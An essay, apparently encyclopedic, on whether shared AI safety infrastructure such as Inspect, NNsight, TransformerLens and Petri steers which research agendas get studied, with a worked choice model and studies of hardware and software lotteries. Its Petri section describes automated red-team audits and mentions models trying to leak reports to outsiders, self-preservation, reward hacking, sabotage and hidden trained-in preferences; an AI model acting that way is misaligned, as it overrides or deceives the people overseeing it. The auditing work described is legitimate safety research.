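# Whether AI safety research infrastructure is neutral between agendas or steers what gets studied

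## What research infrastructure is and what it would mean for it to be neutral

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Researchers disagree about method. Some look inside trained models to find out how they produce their outputs. Others test whether models cheat or deceive when they have the chance, or design ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Still others try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals. An agenda is a line of research with its own questions, methods and explanation of how it would reduce risk from AI.

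Agendas draw on the same limited pools of money and people, so backing one leaves less for the others. Funding shared research infrastructure, such as processors, software and test suites that anyone may use, seems to avoid this trade-off by helping every agenda at once. Critics answer that tools have assumptions built into them, that researchers drift toward whatever the tools make easy, and that current tools favour experiments on existing AI models over work done by argument and proof. The two sides disagree partly about how scientists respond to tools and partly because "neutral" has several meanings.

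### Kinds of research infrastructure

The European Commission's *What are Research Infrastructures?* defines them as "facilities that provide resources and services for research communities", with examples ranging from large scientific instruments to archives and computing networks. The NAIRR Task Force, which planned a national AI research resource for the United States, included data, testbeds, software and expertise alongside computing power. In its *NAIRR TF Final Report 2023* (2023), the task force expected wide access to "grow and diversify approaches to" AI, which goes further than neutrality. In AI safety, research infrastructure means the shared inputs that many projects reuse: compute (processor time), model access, software libraries, trained artefacts, datasets and test suites.

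Compute grants are the simplest kind of research infrastructure. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, supports research on making AI systems behave as intended. When it launched in July 2025, it offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It also offered cash grants of £50,000 to £1 million in the first round, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

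Hosted model access lets researchers study the inside of a very large model without having to run it themselves. A model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of processor memory, spread over many machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large open models running on shared hardware for outside researchers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python, for instance an instruction to set three neurons in layer 16 to a fixed value and return the model's next word. The software turns the instruction into a graph of operations and sends it to the server, which inserts those operations into the model's own computation and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Many people can use one loaded copy of the model this way and share its cost.

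TransformerLens is a good example among software libraries because its creator, Neel Nanda, explained why he built it. After leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, he tried to do independent research and found the open-source tools frustrating, because there was plenty of software for using or training models but very little for studying their internal workings. The library loads any of more than 9,000 open language models, stores their activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output) and lets users delete or replace those activations while the model runs.

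Trained artefacts take substantial resources to make but are easy to copy. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a free collection of them for the company's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Producing the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which is well beyond the means of most university groups.

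The last kind is the test framework. An evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that puts each question to a model, and a scorer that grades the model's answers. In one of Inspect's worked examples, the model reads short stories in which someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and has to say where the absent character will look for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect, according to a statement published by the institute.

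### What empirical and conceptual work need

Model-centric empirical work consists of experiments on existing AI models. For example, a team might fine-tune a model on insecure code, then check whether it also misbehaves in conversations unrelated to code. Such work uses models, compute, software, test data and engineers' time, which is nearly everything in the catalogue above.

Conceptual work proceeds mainly by argument, definition and proof. It includes agent foundations, which tries to define agency and rational choice precisely, and theoretical work on eliciting knowledge from models. Its main inputs are researchers' time and colleagues who will find flaws in their arguments.

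In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead classifies research by how people can check it, and reserves "conceptual" for work they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. This groups mathematics with experimental science, because mathematicians are good at telling whether a proof is right. For infrastructure, the resources a project uses are a more useful criterion, and they put a proof much closer to a philosophical argument than to an experiment on a thousand processors. The boundary also shifts over time. As Carlsmith points out, researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that began as pure argument.

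### Neutral in access, in ownership and in effect

Infrastructure is neutral in access if researchers can use it on the same terms whatever their agenda. It is neutral in ownership if the body that runs it has no stake in which agenda or company does well. It is neutral in effect if it does not change how attractive each agenda is relative to the others.

Infrastructure can have some of these properties and lack others. Anyone can download Gemma Scope 2, but Google DeepMind made it for its own models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free cluster of 256 A100 processors for machine learning safety, but new outside applicants must have a Schmidt Sciences grant for AI safety research, according to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*. Owners can also change, as when Anthropic handed its testing tool Petri to a nonprofit.

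NDIF is largely neutral in both access and ownership. The US National Science Foundation funds it, a team at Northeastern University develops it, and NDIF gives out free keys and opens all its hosted models to the public. Its ownership is arguably not fully neutral, since its director, David Bau, is an interpretability researcher and so has some interest in the success of work on model internals. But even if a body with no research interests took it over, a researcher studying the internals of a 405-billion-parameter model would still save months of engineering, while one trying to prove a theorem about supervision would save almost nothing. The service would then be neutral in access and ownership but would still make research on model internals easier relative to theoretical work on supervision.

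Compute credits raise the same difficulty inside a single fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists research areas roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Near the theoretical end, the Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites work on formal guarantees and impossibility results for methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. A team working on those problems has less use for cloud credits than a team running experiments. The gap may be narrower for credits that pay for conversations with language models, which Carlsmith has found helpful for thinking through conceptual questions. Cash is closer to neutral in effect because each team can spend it on whatever it lacks.

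Infrastructure can also favor one kind of empirical work over another. GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, written in the days of GPT-3, contrasts probing an existing model for anti-Muslim bias, which probably took less than $100 of compute, with training a leading model from scratch, which took enormously more. Access to finished models helps with the first project and large compute grants with the second. On a smaller scale, the TransformerLens library has experimental support for Mamba, a family of language models with a different design from the usual transformer, but its suite for verifying models does not cover them because, according to the documentation, the suite has "transformer-shaped assumptions".

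### A model of researchers' choices

A simple choice model makes neutrality in effect precise. It is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers, and it estimates nothing about the real field. Let agenda i have a value v_i to the researchers who might take it up and a cost c_i of working on it, in the same units. Its share of researchers is

share_i = exp(v_i − c_i) / Σ_k exp(v_k − c_k)

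where the sum runs over all agendas. Economists use this form, the logit, for choices among options when people's tastes vary: better options attract more people, though never everybody.

Suppose infrastructure cuts the cost of agenda i by d_i. Before the cuts, the ratio of agenda i's share to agenda j's was exp((v_i − c_i) − (v_j − c_j)), because the sum cancels when one share is divided by the other. The cuts multiply this ratio by exp(d_i − d_j). That factor equals 1 only when d_i = d_j, so in this model infrastructure is neutral in effect only if it cuts every agenda's costs by the same amount.

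Giving every agenda the same percentage discount on compute is neutral in access, but it still moves researchers toward agendas with larger compute bills, because those agendas save more. Suppose a grant halves everyone's compute bill, and compute costs one agenda 2 units and another 0.2. The first saves 1 unit and the second 0.1. If each agenda's share of researchers is proportional to exp(−cost), the ratio of the first agenda's share to the second's rises by a factor of exp(0.9), or about 2.5.

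Suppose three agendas start out equally attractive, with a third of the researchers each, and then receive cuts of 1, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of these cuts are about 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 5.37, gives new shares of about 51%, 31% and 19%.

| Agenda | Cost cut | Researchers before, of 100 | Researchers after, of 100 | Researchers after, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33 | 51 | 101 |
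| B | 0.5 | 33 | 31 | 61 |
| C | 0 | 33 | 19 | 37 |

(Figures rounded.)

Agenda B's share falls slightly even though B receives help, because A receives more. With A's cut at 1 and C's at 0, B would need a cut of about 0.62 to keep its one-third share.

Steering is a change in what researchers study that comes from the infrastructure and not from the merits of the questions. It clearly happens here, because the values v_i did not change. Displacement is a fall in the absolute amount of work on an agenda, so it also depends on the size of the field. If the field stays at 100 people, C drops from 33 people to 19. If the field doubles while the cuts take effect, C ends up with 37 people, four more than it started with, though its share is much smaller. C returns to its original size when the field has grown by about 79%, since 19% of 179 people is roughly 33.

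Both sides can cite the last column. A defender of the infrastructure will compare 37 with 33 and say that nobody lost anything. A critic will say that an evenly supported field of 200 would have had 67 people on agenda C. Which comparison is fair depends on why the extra hundred people joined the field. If the tools drew them in, they would not otherwise have been available to work on C, so 67 was never achievable and the defender's comparison is fair. If they would have joined anyway, the critic's comparison is fair.

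Among other simplifications, the model holds the value of each agenda fixed, although a good tool can make an agenda more promising as well as easier to pursue. It also assumes that every other agenda loses people to A in proportion to its size. In reality, somebody running experiments on AI models can switch to a related experimental agenda far more easily than somebody trained in logic can, so tools that make one empirical agenda easier to pursue may draw people mostly from other empirical agendas.

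Infrastructure that is neutral in effect isn't necessarily good, either. Some research is harder to do than other research before any funder gets involved, and a funder who leaves those differences alone preserves any distortion they cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think there is such a distortion in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. They examined 184 papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% worked on models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, although much stronger open models had become available. They attribute part of the gap to engineering and infrastructure barriers. The survey does not show whether barriers or preferences explain the gap, and Nanda writes in the notes to TransformerLens that one attraction of the field is that small models are enough for many important problems. Still, if barriers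 account for even some of the gap, hosted access to large models would change what people study, and many would see that change as correcting a distortion.

### Where the positions part

Defenders and critics of shared infrastructure could accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it. One disagreement is over whether tools have assumptions built into them. A library that only exposes a model's activations might help every way of studying them about equally, while a library built around one theory of what the activations mean would mainly help people who hold that theory.

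Making some research easier may not change what researchers study very much. The worked example assumes that they respond quite strongly to convenience. If they responded a fifth as strongly, the same changes would shift the three shares only to about 37%, 33% and 30%, and few people would notice. Researchers also choose topics because of conviction, training and what their supervisors work on, and we need evidence to tell how much convenience matters in comparison.

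How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. If a tool draws people toward a weak agenda for a year, until they see poor results and leave, it may do little harm and help them learn that the agenda is weak. The tool does more harm if, by then, students have built their skills around it and reviewers expect its use.

Most of the infrastructure described here makes conceptual work little or no easier, so in the model, conceptual work's share of the field falls if researchers' choices depend at all on how easy the work is. Whether fewer people do conceptual work as a result depends on how fast the field grows and on whether the newcomers attracted by good tools would ever have considered working without them.

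## The case that shared infrastructure favours no agenda

Many AI safety experiments on different topics need the same software. A team testing whether models will help with cyberattacks and a team testing whether they deceive users both have to send thousands of prompts to a model, give it tools in a sealed-off environment, record what it does and grade the results. If every team writes its own code for this, they duplicate each other's work. Supporters of shared infrastructure usually begin by arguing that it avoids this waste, and they say more about cost and openness than about neutrality.

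### Shared costs and uncertain funders

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for deceptive behaviour, ran tens of thousands of test samples on its own software before it switched to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's test framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists "avoiding duplication of effort" as the first reason for the switch. Apollo had also found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software. It weighed these benefits against weeks of migration, slower delivery of new features and less control over design. After a three-month trial, it decided that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

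Suppose that *n* teams each need software that takes *F* months of work to build, and that adapting a shared version takes each team *a* months. Building separately takes *nF* months in total and sharing takes *F* + *na*, so sharing saves (*n* − 1)*F* − *na*. If ten teams need software that takes 12 months to build and 1 month to adapt (invented figures), the total falls from 120 months to 22. Apollo's drawbacks are all part of *a*. Teams whose needs differ from the builders' have a larger *a* and save less, and if *a* is larger than *F* they are better off writing their own software.

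Shared tools also appeal to funders who do not know which agenda will succeed. In autumn 2025 the nonprofit Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 to keep maintaining Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who created TransformerLens, gave $20,000. He wrote that evaluations were not his field, but that there was a clear case for better open-source tooling, "which is often neglected". He could support evaluation research without deciding which of its questions were best. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, added $10,000.

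Shared infrastructure can hedge against uncertainty about which agenda will matter, depending on how many agendas it helps and by how much. Suppose a funder believes that exactly one of five agendas will matter and gives each a 20% chance. Giving all the money to one agenda buys 10 units of progress there, so the expected useful progress is 2 units. Splitting the money equally buys 2 units on each agenda, which guarantees 2 units of useful progress. If the same money instead buys a tool that adds 4 units to each of four agendas and nothing to the fifth, the expected useful progress is 3.2 units.

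The tool does better because many teams can use the same software at once, whereas two teams cannot spend the same pound. It is still not neutral in effect, since the fifth agenda gets nothing. A funder who gives that agenda more than about a 29% chance of being the one that matters, and splits the rest evenly among the others, would do better to fund it directly. Funding the tool therefore works as a hedge for funders without a strong view about which agenda matters, provided that the tool helps enough of the agendas, and helps them enough.

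Tools can also outlast the project that prompted them. UK AISI developed Inspect for its own testing and released it in May 2024 to share its evaluation capabilities, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Anthropic's researchers later built Petri, their automated auditing tool, on top of Inspect. However, Arcadia Impact reported that over time, changes to the software that tests rely on break some tests and alter how others behave without anyone noticing.

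The claim that shared infrastructure favours no agenda is an inference from openness. If anyone may use a tool for any purpose, the reasoning goes, its builder has not chosen between purposes. None of these builders and funders makes that claim about its own tools. At Inspect's launch, the Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, argued for openness, calling for "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", as UKAuthority reported. Nanda and Hobbhahn wrote about usefulness. Anthropic used the word "neutral" about Petri, but it was referring to ownership and how people would view the results. Biology offers some support for the inference, since open tools seem to have broadened research there. How far it holds in AI safety depends on what the tools let people do.

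### Inspect

Inspect's dataset, solver and scorer are separate pieces of code, so a researcher can keep a set of questions and change how the model answers them, or keep both and grade the answers differently. The licence allows anyone to copy, modify and sell the software, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists additions by outsiders, including a tool from the research group Transluce for searching records of what AI agents did, and a package for checking how accurately one model grades another.

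The UK AI Security Institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. When the Institute opened the Inspect Evals library, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* listed coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards, reasoning and general knowledge among the library's subjects. Its users include METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Institute staff working on cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and model internals all wrote in support of Arcadia Impact's funding request. Arcadia had asked users for these statements, so they are not a random sample, but they show that one library serves teams with quite different questions.

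These teams can all turn their questions into a task for a model and a score for its output. Inspect makes few assumptions about the task, so it fits a great many projects. But a mathematician trying to define what counts as an agent doesn't have a model to test or an output to score.

The library is also less flexible than the framework underneath it. Users told Arcadia Impact that changing a test's scorer, solver or secure environment often meant editing the source code. And someone has to choose which tests go into a library. OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, praises the Institute in *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) for including self-improvement by AI models, then a speculative risk, in its evaluations and so "setting the agenda" for discussion of it. Including it may well have been a good choice, but it was a choice about which risks deserve attention.

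### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is closer to neutral between techniques. Most techniques for studying a model's internals insert code between two steps of its computation. The NNsight library turns that code into a graph, with getters that copy values out of the model's computation and setters that put values back in. In the three-neuron experiment mentioned earlier, a setter changes the model's completion of "The truth is the" from "truth" to "lie". The main formal rule is that the graph may not contain loops, so an experiment cannot use a value from late in the computation to change an earlier step of the same run.

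Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NNsight to meet the requirement that users can express any experiment they could have run on their own machines with PyTorch, the standard programming library. It covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations. A researcher can read activations, alter them, compute gradients (how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly), edit the model's weights, or train added components such as sparse autoencoders. The software contains no theory of what the activations mean, so a researcher who thinks sparse autoencoders are a mistake can find it as useful as one who relies on them.

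Letting many users share one loaded copy of a model is an example of how shared infrastructure spares researchers from duplicating work. On an ordinary research cluster, each user would have to handle loading, storage and memory alone.

The service is still limited to models with public weights that its operators choose to host, so it can't help researchers who want to know what happens inside the leading companies' closed models. Even though it treats every technique for studying internals equally, it gives a large advantage to research on internals, as the comparison with theoretical work on supervision showed.

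### How Petri works

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate the search for bad behaviour in AI models. An auditor model designs a scenario and runs a conversation with the target, which is the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript.

An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of what to look for. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* works through one about a user early in a manic episode. The auditor gives the target an ordinary system prompt and then writes as the user, who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada. The target sees only the messages and tools the auditor sets up. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.

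If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try again. It might drop the detail about the savings and ask for spontaneous road trip ideas. Only the auditor has a record of the first attempt, so it can test whether the target is still cautious when the request is softer.

The audit runs for at most 30 turns by default. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of 38 dimensions, citing particular messages. In the manic-episode example, it might give 6 for unprompted flattery, 4 for concerning behaviour, and 1 for awareness of being in a test. Some dimensions cover the audit itself, such as whether the scenario was realistic, so that researchers can discard failed audits.

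Version 3.0, released in May 2026, now runs the auditor and the target as separate programs linked by a channel. The auditor sends commands through the channel, and the target receives them as ordinary events in a conversation. A user can therefore replace the target with a different kind of system without changing the auditor. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this with three companies' coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each with its real system prompt and tools.

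People have used Petri for several lines of work. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research. Early users also studied self-preservation, reward hacking (following the letter of a task but not its spirit) and the character of models. These questions differ, but they are all about what existing models do in conversations and simulated tasks.

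### What the handover changed

Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs with version 3.0 (Mitchell, 8 May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI company so that its results would be "seen as neutral and credible".

In the first published comparison, covering 14 models and 111 scenarios, Anthropic found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. That may have been accurate, but readers had to trust a company that was scoring its own product against its competitors'. Anthropic had already reduced this problem before the handover. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran every scenario twice, once with an auditor from Anthropic and once with one from OpenAI, and had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge every transcript. With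 181 scenarios, this produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well.

Using judges from different model families guards against a model favouring its own family, but it doesn't change the instructions that all the judges share. A new owner inherits those instructions too. After the handover, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes 38 built-in judging dimensions, the same number as in version 2.0, which suggests the criteria did not change much.

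Those criteria contain judgments that reasonable people dispute. In Anthropic's early audits, some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing in a simulated company to outsiders. Anthropic considered this generally inappropriate for current systems, since they often have only part of the relevant information and might leak private data. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Someone who thinks a capable AI agent should report serious fraud could still count some of the other attempts as good conduct, and neither view follows from who owns the software.

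The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Anthropic warned that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, a number it called "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model shows a behaviour at full strength in every scenario that invites it and in no others. If 10 of the 181 scenarios invite it, the model's average on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.06. If 40 do, the same model averages 0.22. Comparisons between models are safer, as Anthropic says, because every model is tested on the same mix. But if one model flatters users about their health and another about their business plans, the balance between health and business scenarios can determine which scores worse.

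### How far users have replaced the defaults

Defenders of Petri can reply that users don't have to accept Anthropic's scenarios or judging criteria. Both are text files, and a user can replace either with one command-line option. Anthropic released the tool expecting people to refine its pilot metrics or write their own. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* makes this even easier by generating scenarios and criteria from a short description of a behaviour.

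*Distill to Detect* (2026) shows how much of Petri a team can change. The paper is about models deliberately given a harmless hidden preference during training, for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. Petri's default scenarios are not designed to reveal such preferences and none of its 38 dimensions rewards finding them, so the standard version would have missed many. The researchers wrote five new seeds and a new prompt telling the auditor to ask very short questions, such as "Pick one", and rewind after each answer. They also replaced the judge's scoring with a simple test of whether the auditor had named the right preference, but kept the underlying auditor software. Their detection method, which amplifies hidden preferences, raised the modified Petri's success rate from 27% to 97% of sessions in one test.

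Other teams have kept more of Petri's defaults. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which concerns training methods that limit unwanted side effects, supplied its own descriptions of the traits the auditor should look for. It then used Petri's default "concerning" score to select 50 prompts from each model's audits for further testing, so Anthropic's idea of what is concerning helped decide what the later tests covered. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) began with the 181 default seeds, removed 32 that did not suit its purposes and drew 50 at random from the rest for its main scaling experiments.

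Keeping the defaults can be reasonable. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) tested whether any of Petri's 38 dimensions could reliably distinguish an ordinary model from a version with its safety behaviour removed. The "concerning" dimension did so almost perfectly. Some of the others failed because they either measured things unrelated to safety or never registered anything.

So users do replace the parts when their question requires it, but four papers cannot show how often people change the defaults. They also leave out anyone who found Petri unsuited to their question and chose another tool or another question. At least one developer preferred to rebuild it. *Petri-Style Harness* is an independent imitation, and one version lets the auditor alter the target's internal activations as well as talk to it.

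Replacing the defaults has a drawback that modularity cannot remove. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that changing the judging dimensions between two runs makes their scores incomparable. A team with its own criteria can still compare models by running all of them again, but it cannot compare its results with everyone else's. Part of the attraction of a shared tool, as Apollo said of Inspect, is that people can share tests and understand one another's work. The more researchers in a field value this, the more a team loses by departing from the standard version.

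When more parts are replaceable, researchers also make more decisions that affect the result. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an automated auditor elicits can depend on the background material researchers supply. Two teams could therefore use identical scenarios and criteria and still find different rates of misbehaviour.

### Independent governance and open calls

Handing a tool to a nonprofit removes one company's control, but others may not see the new owner as neutral. A nonprofit can have no commercial interests and still hold firm views about which risks matter. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some third-party evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about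 the independence of the organisations that test models for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Shared infrastructure also needs money, and a project's main funder largely decides how much work gets done, even if someone else runs the project day to day. The UK AI Security Institute has paid for most of the work on Inspect Evals since the project began. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked the Institute to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. Budget limits and a new tax requirement reduced the team to 1.2, so Arcadia turned to outside donors.

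Independent development can also be concentrated in one organisation. Meridian Labs now develops Petri, helps develop Inspect and makes Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. This probably helps the three tools work together, but it also means one organisation's design decisions affect a large share of the field's behavioural testing.

The remaining safeguard is to let researchers decide what the infrastructure is for, through open calls for proposals or by building what users ask for. Funders then do not have to choose between agendas, and users generally know their own needs better than funders do. If this favours a popular agenda, that agenda may be popular because it is good.

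But demand reflects the field as it already is. Suppose an open call for computing time attracts 60 applications from one agenda, 30 from a second and 10 from a third. If the proposals are equally good and reviewers accept a fifth of them, the agendas receive 12, 6 and 2 awards. Every applicant had the same chance, and the call has reproduced the existing distribution almost exactly. If the winners use their awards to train students who apply to the next round, an early lead can last, whether it came from merit, an earlier grant or fashion. People whose work needs no computing time never apply, so reviewers do not see them as unmet demand.

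Inspect Evals is a small example of the same thing. In June 2025 Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen people who already worked on evaluations. When it asked users for feedback that September, the detailed replies came from six staff at the UK AI Security Institute and two at CAISI. They asked for tests that are more reliable, easier to modify and easier to run in large numbers. Meeting these sensible requests will make the library better for the kind of work those eight people do. Neither the interviews nor the detailed replies included researchers who might have used a different kind of tool if one had existed.

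Funders could correct for this by reserving part of their money for neglected agendas, or by counting an agenda's lack of support in its favour. They would then have to decide which neglected agendas deserve help and which are neglected for good reason, and an open call was supposed to spare them that decision.

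## The case that infrastructure steers research

Critics of shared infrastructure argue that a tool can be open to everyone and still change what people study. They describe five ways this can happen. A tool makes some work easier relative to other work. It may be built around a particular theory of the subject. Researchers can come to define progress by the scores it produces. People who have learned to use it want to keep using it, and reviewers and funders may favour work done with it because the results are easy to judge. Most of the evidence comes from historical accounts and interviews in machine learning and biology, though there is one direct study of AI safety.

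### The hardware lottery

The best-known version of the argument is about processors. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI models.

Researchers had most of the ideas needed for deep networks early on. Backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, dates from 1963 in Hooker's account, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. A type of network suited to images appeared in 1982, and by 1989 researchers were training it with backpropagation. Yet deep networks took about three decades to win wide acceptance.

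Hooker attributes much of the delay to processors. Training a network mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations and done simultaneously. Ordinary processors (CPUs) handle instructions one at a time and move data to and from memory through a single channel, so they could not cope with networks of many layers. Researchers were pointing out the need for parallel hardware by the early 1980s, but most of the specialised AI machines that engineers built, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited programs that reason with logical rules. A few chips for neural networks followed in the 1990s, but they were expensive to improve and no consumer market existed to fund the work.

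The solution was the graphics processor (GPU), developed for video games, which draws images by doing many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs to train neural networks. Deeper networks became practical, and results on image recognition improved sharply from 2011. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

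Programming languages had also favoured rule-based AI over neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules, and students of AI had to learn LISP or Prolog, which were well suited to logical expressions but made neural networks cumbersome to build. Hooker suspects that this fit with the available languages helped rule-based AI stay popular for so long.

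The better idea won decades late, although defenders of infrastructure can point out that it did win, and that no funder had to plan it. This history also covers only an idea that eventually got the hardware it needed. Good ideas that never got theirs go unrecorded, which makes it hard to show that they exist. Hooker concedes that we can rarely know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different machines.

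Researchers also influence their tools. In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), Saphra, Cho and colleagues accept that hardware guides research, but they recommend writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Chip designers do respond to research. When Hooker wrote, they were working to support ways of compressing neural networks that existing chips handled badly. But a new chip then cost $30–80 million and took two or three years, so manufacturers wanted a large, lasting market, which a small research agenda cannot offer. Software is much easier to influence. Neel Nanda, for example, wrote TransformerLens because the existing tools frustrated him.

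Moving code off mainstream hardware can break it or slow it down, even when software exists for the new hardware. Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tested functions from three popular machine-learning libraries on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. For each library they took the 20 most-used functions and a random sample from the full range. In PyTorch, 8% of the functions failed at least partly on the GPU and 44% on the TPU. Of the 43 functions they could time on both, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU.

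Mince and colleagues found that PyTorch's 20 most popular functions failed on TPUs about as often as its other functions. They had expected the popular functions to work on more kinds of hardware, which is what should happen if library developers simply follow demand. Nearly all the functions they tested in JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, worked on both GPUs and TPUs. So how hard it is to switch hardware depends partly on choices that a tool's builders make.

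### Software that makes some methods easy

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, found what they call a software lottery in natural language processing. They interviewed 26 researchers, about two-thirds of them academics, between November 2022 and May 2023. They recruited people across career stages, employers and research areas, and asked them to suggest others. The interviews averaged 58 minutes and began by asking participants to compare the field at the start of their careers with the field now. The team labelled passages by theme, agreed on a common set of labels, and had a member who had not been at the interview apply them.

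Interviewees remembered writing code from scratch for each project or using software made by their own research group. One recalled spending "like 90% of our time re-implementing papers". After shared frameworks such as PyTorch spread, methods with code in a popular framework became easy to use and compare against. "Things that software makes easy, people are going to do," one researcher said. Some mid-career interviewees strongly disliked Python, which one called "a horrible language", but they used it for most of their research because it had the good tools.

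The same thing happened with models. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited the paper that introduced BERT, a language model that researchers could download and adapt to their own tasks. Not all of them used the model, but no other paper had ever been cited by close to that share.

Interviewees also described large benefits. Getting a new student started used to take six months and now took a few weeks, and many said they could take on bigger projects. Gururaja and colleagues describe successful tools as a kind of implicit funding, which helps projects that fit the tools and makes other projects harder by comparison. This is the effect in the choice model above, where an agenda loses researchers because the others became easier to work on.

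Tools can also make the unaided agenda harder to work on, which that model leaves out. Interviewees said that reviewers had come to expect more. They said everybody used to know that Google's system was better and nobody had to match it, but now papers had to. Once most people have strong tools, someone working without them has to do more than before to publish the same idea. Tools can then reduce the amount of research on an agenda even if they take no money from it and the field is growing.

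These are recollections, and people can be wrong about why they chose a method. Citation counts confirm that the field concentrated on a few tools, but they don't show why. The sample also leans heavily towards North America. It includes only people with at least three publications in the area, which leaves out anyone who quit early because the tools did not suit their ideas, so it may understate the effect.

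The interviews also suggest a limit on how long steering lasts. After an important new method appears, many researchers apply it to one task after another. Eventually the results stop being surprising, these papers become harder to publish, and researchers start looking for the method's flaws or for something new. If AI safety follows the same cycle, a tool might attract many researchers for a few years and then lose them. But several interviewees thought the latest cycle had narrowed their field more than earlier ones.

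### Access to models in AI safety

The most direct evidence from AI safety concerns model access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 AI researchers. They collected papers published since 2020 by five AI organisations, added relevant papers that cited them, and recorded how each team accessed the models it studied. Some teams used models that they or their employer had built. Others used open models or an API, which lets a program send prompts to a company's model and receive its output.

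| Research area | All papers | Own organisation's model | Open model | API | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(Number of papers. "Alignment" here means work on making models helpful, honest and less toxic, and "robustness" means work on making them cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs.)

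Five of the six papers that relied entirely on an API were evaluations. Researchers can often run an evaluation using only a model's answers to prompts, but interpretability research requires them to see and change what happens inside the model. We can't tell from the table whether access determined the topic or the reverse, since someone who had already decided to study a model's internals would not have chosen an API.

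Seven of the twelve researchers interviewed, all based mainly in universities, said access could decide whether a project went ahead. One said their group had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how further training changes models, but could not do so without a practical way to provide that training. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to use instead.

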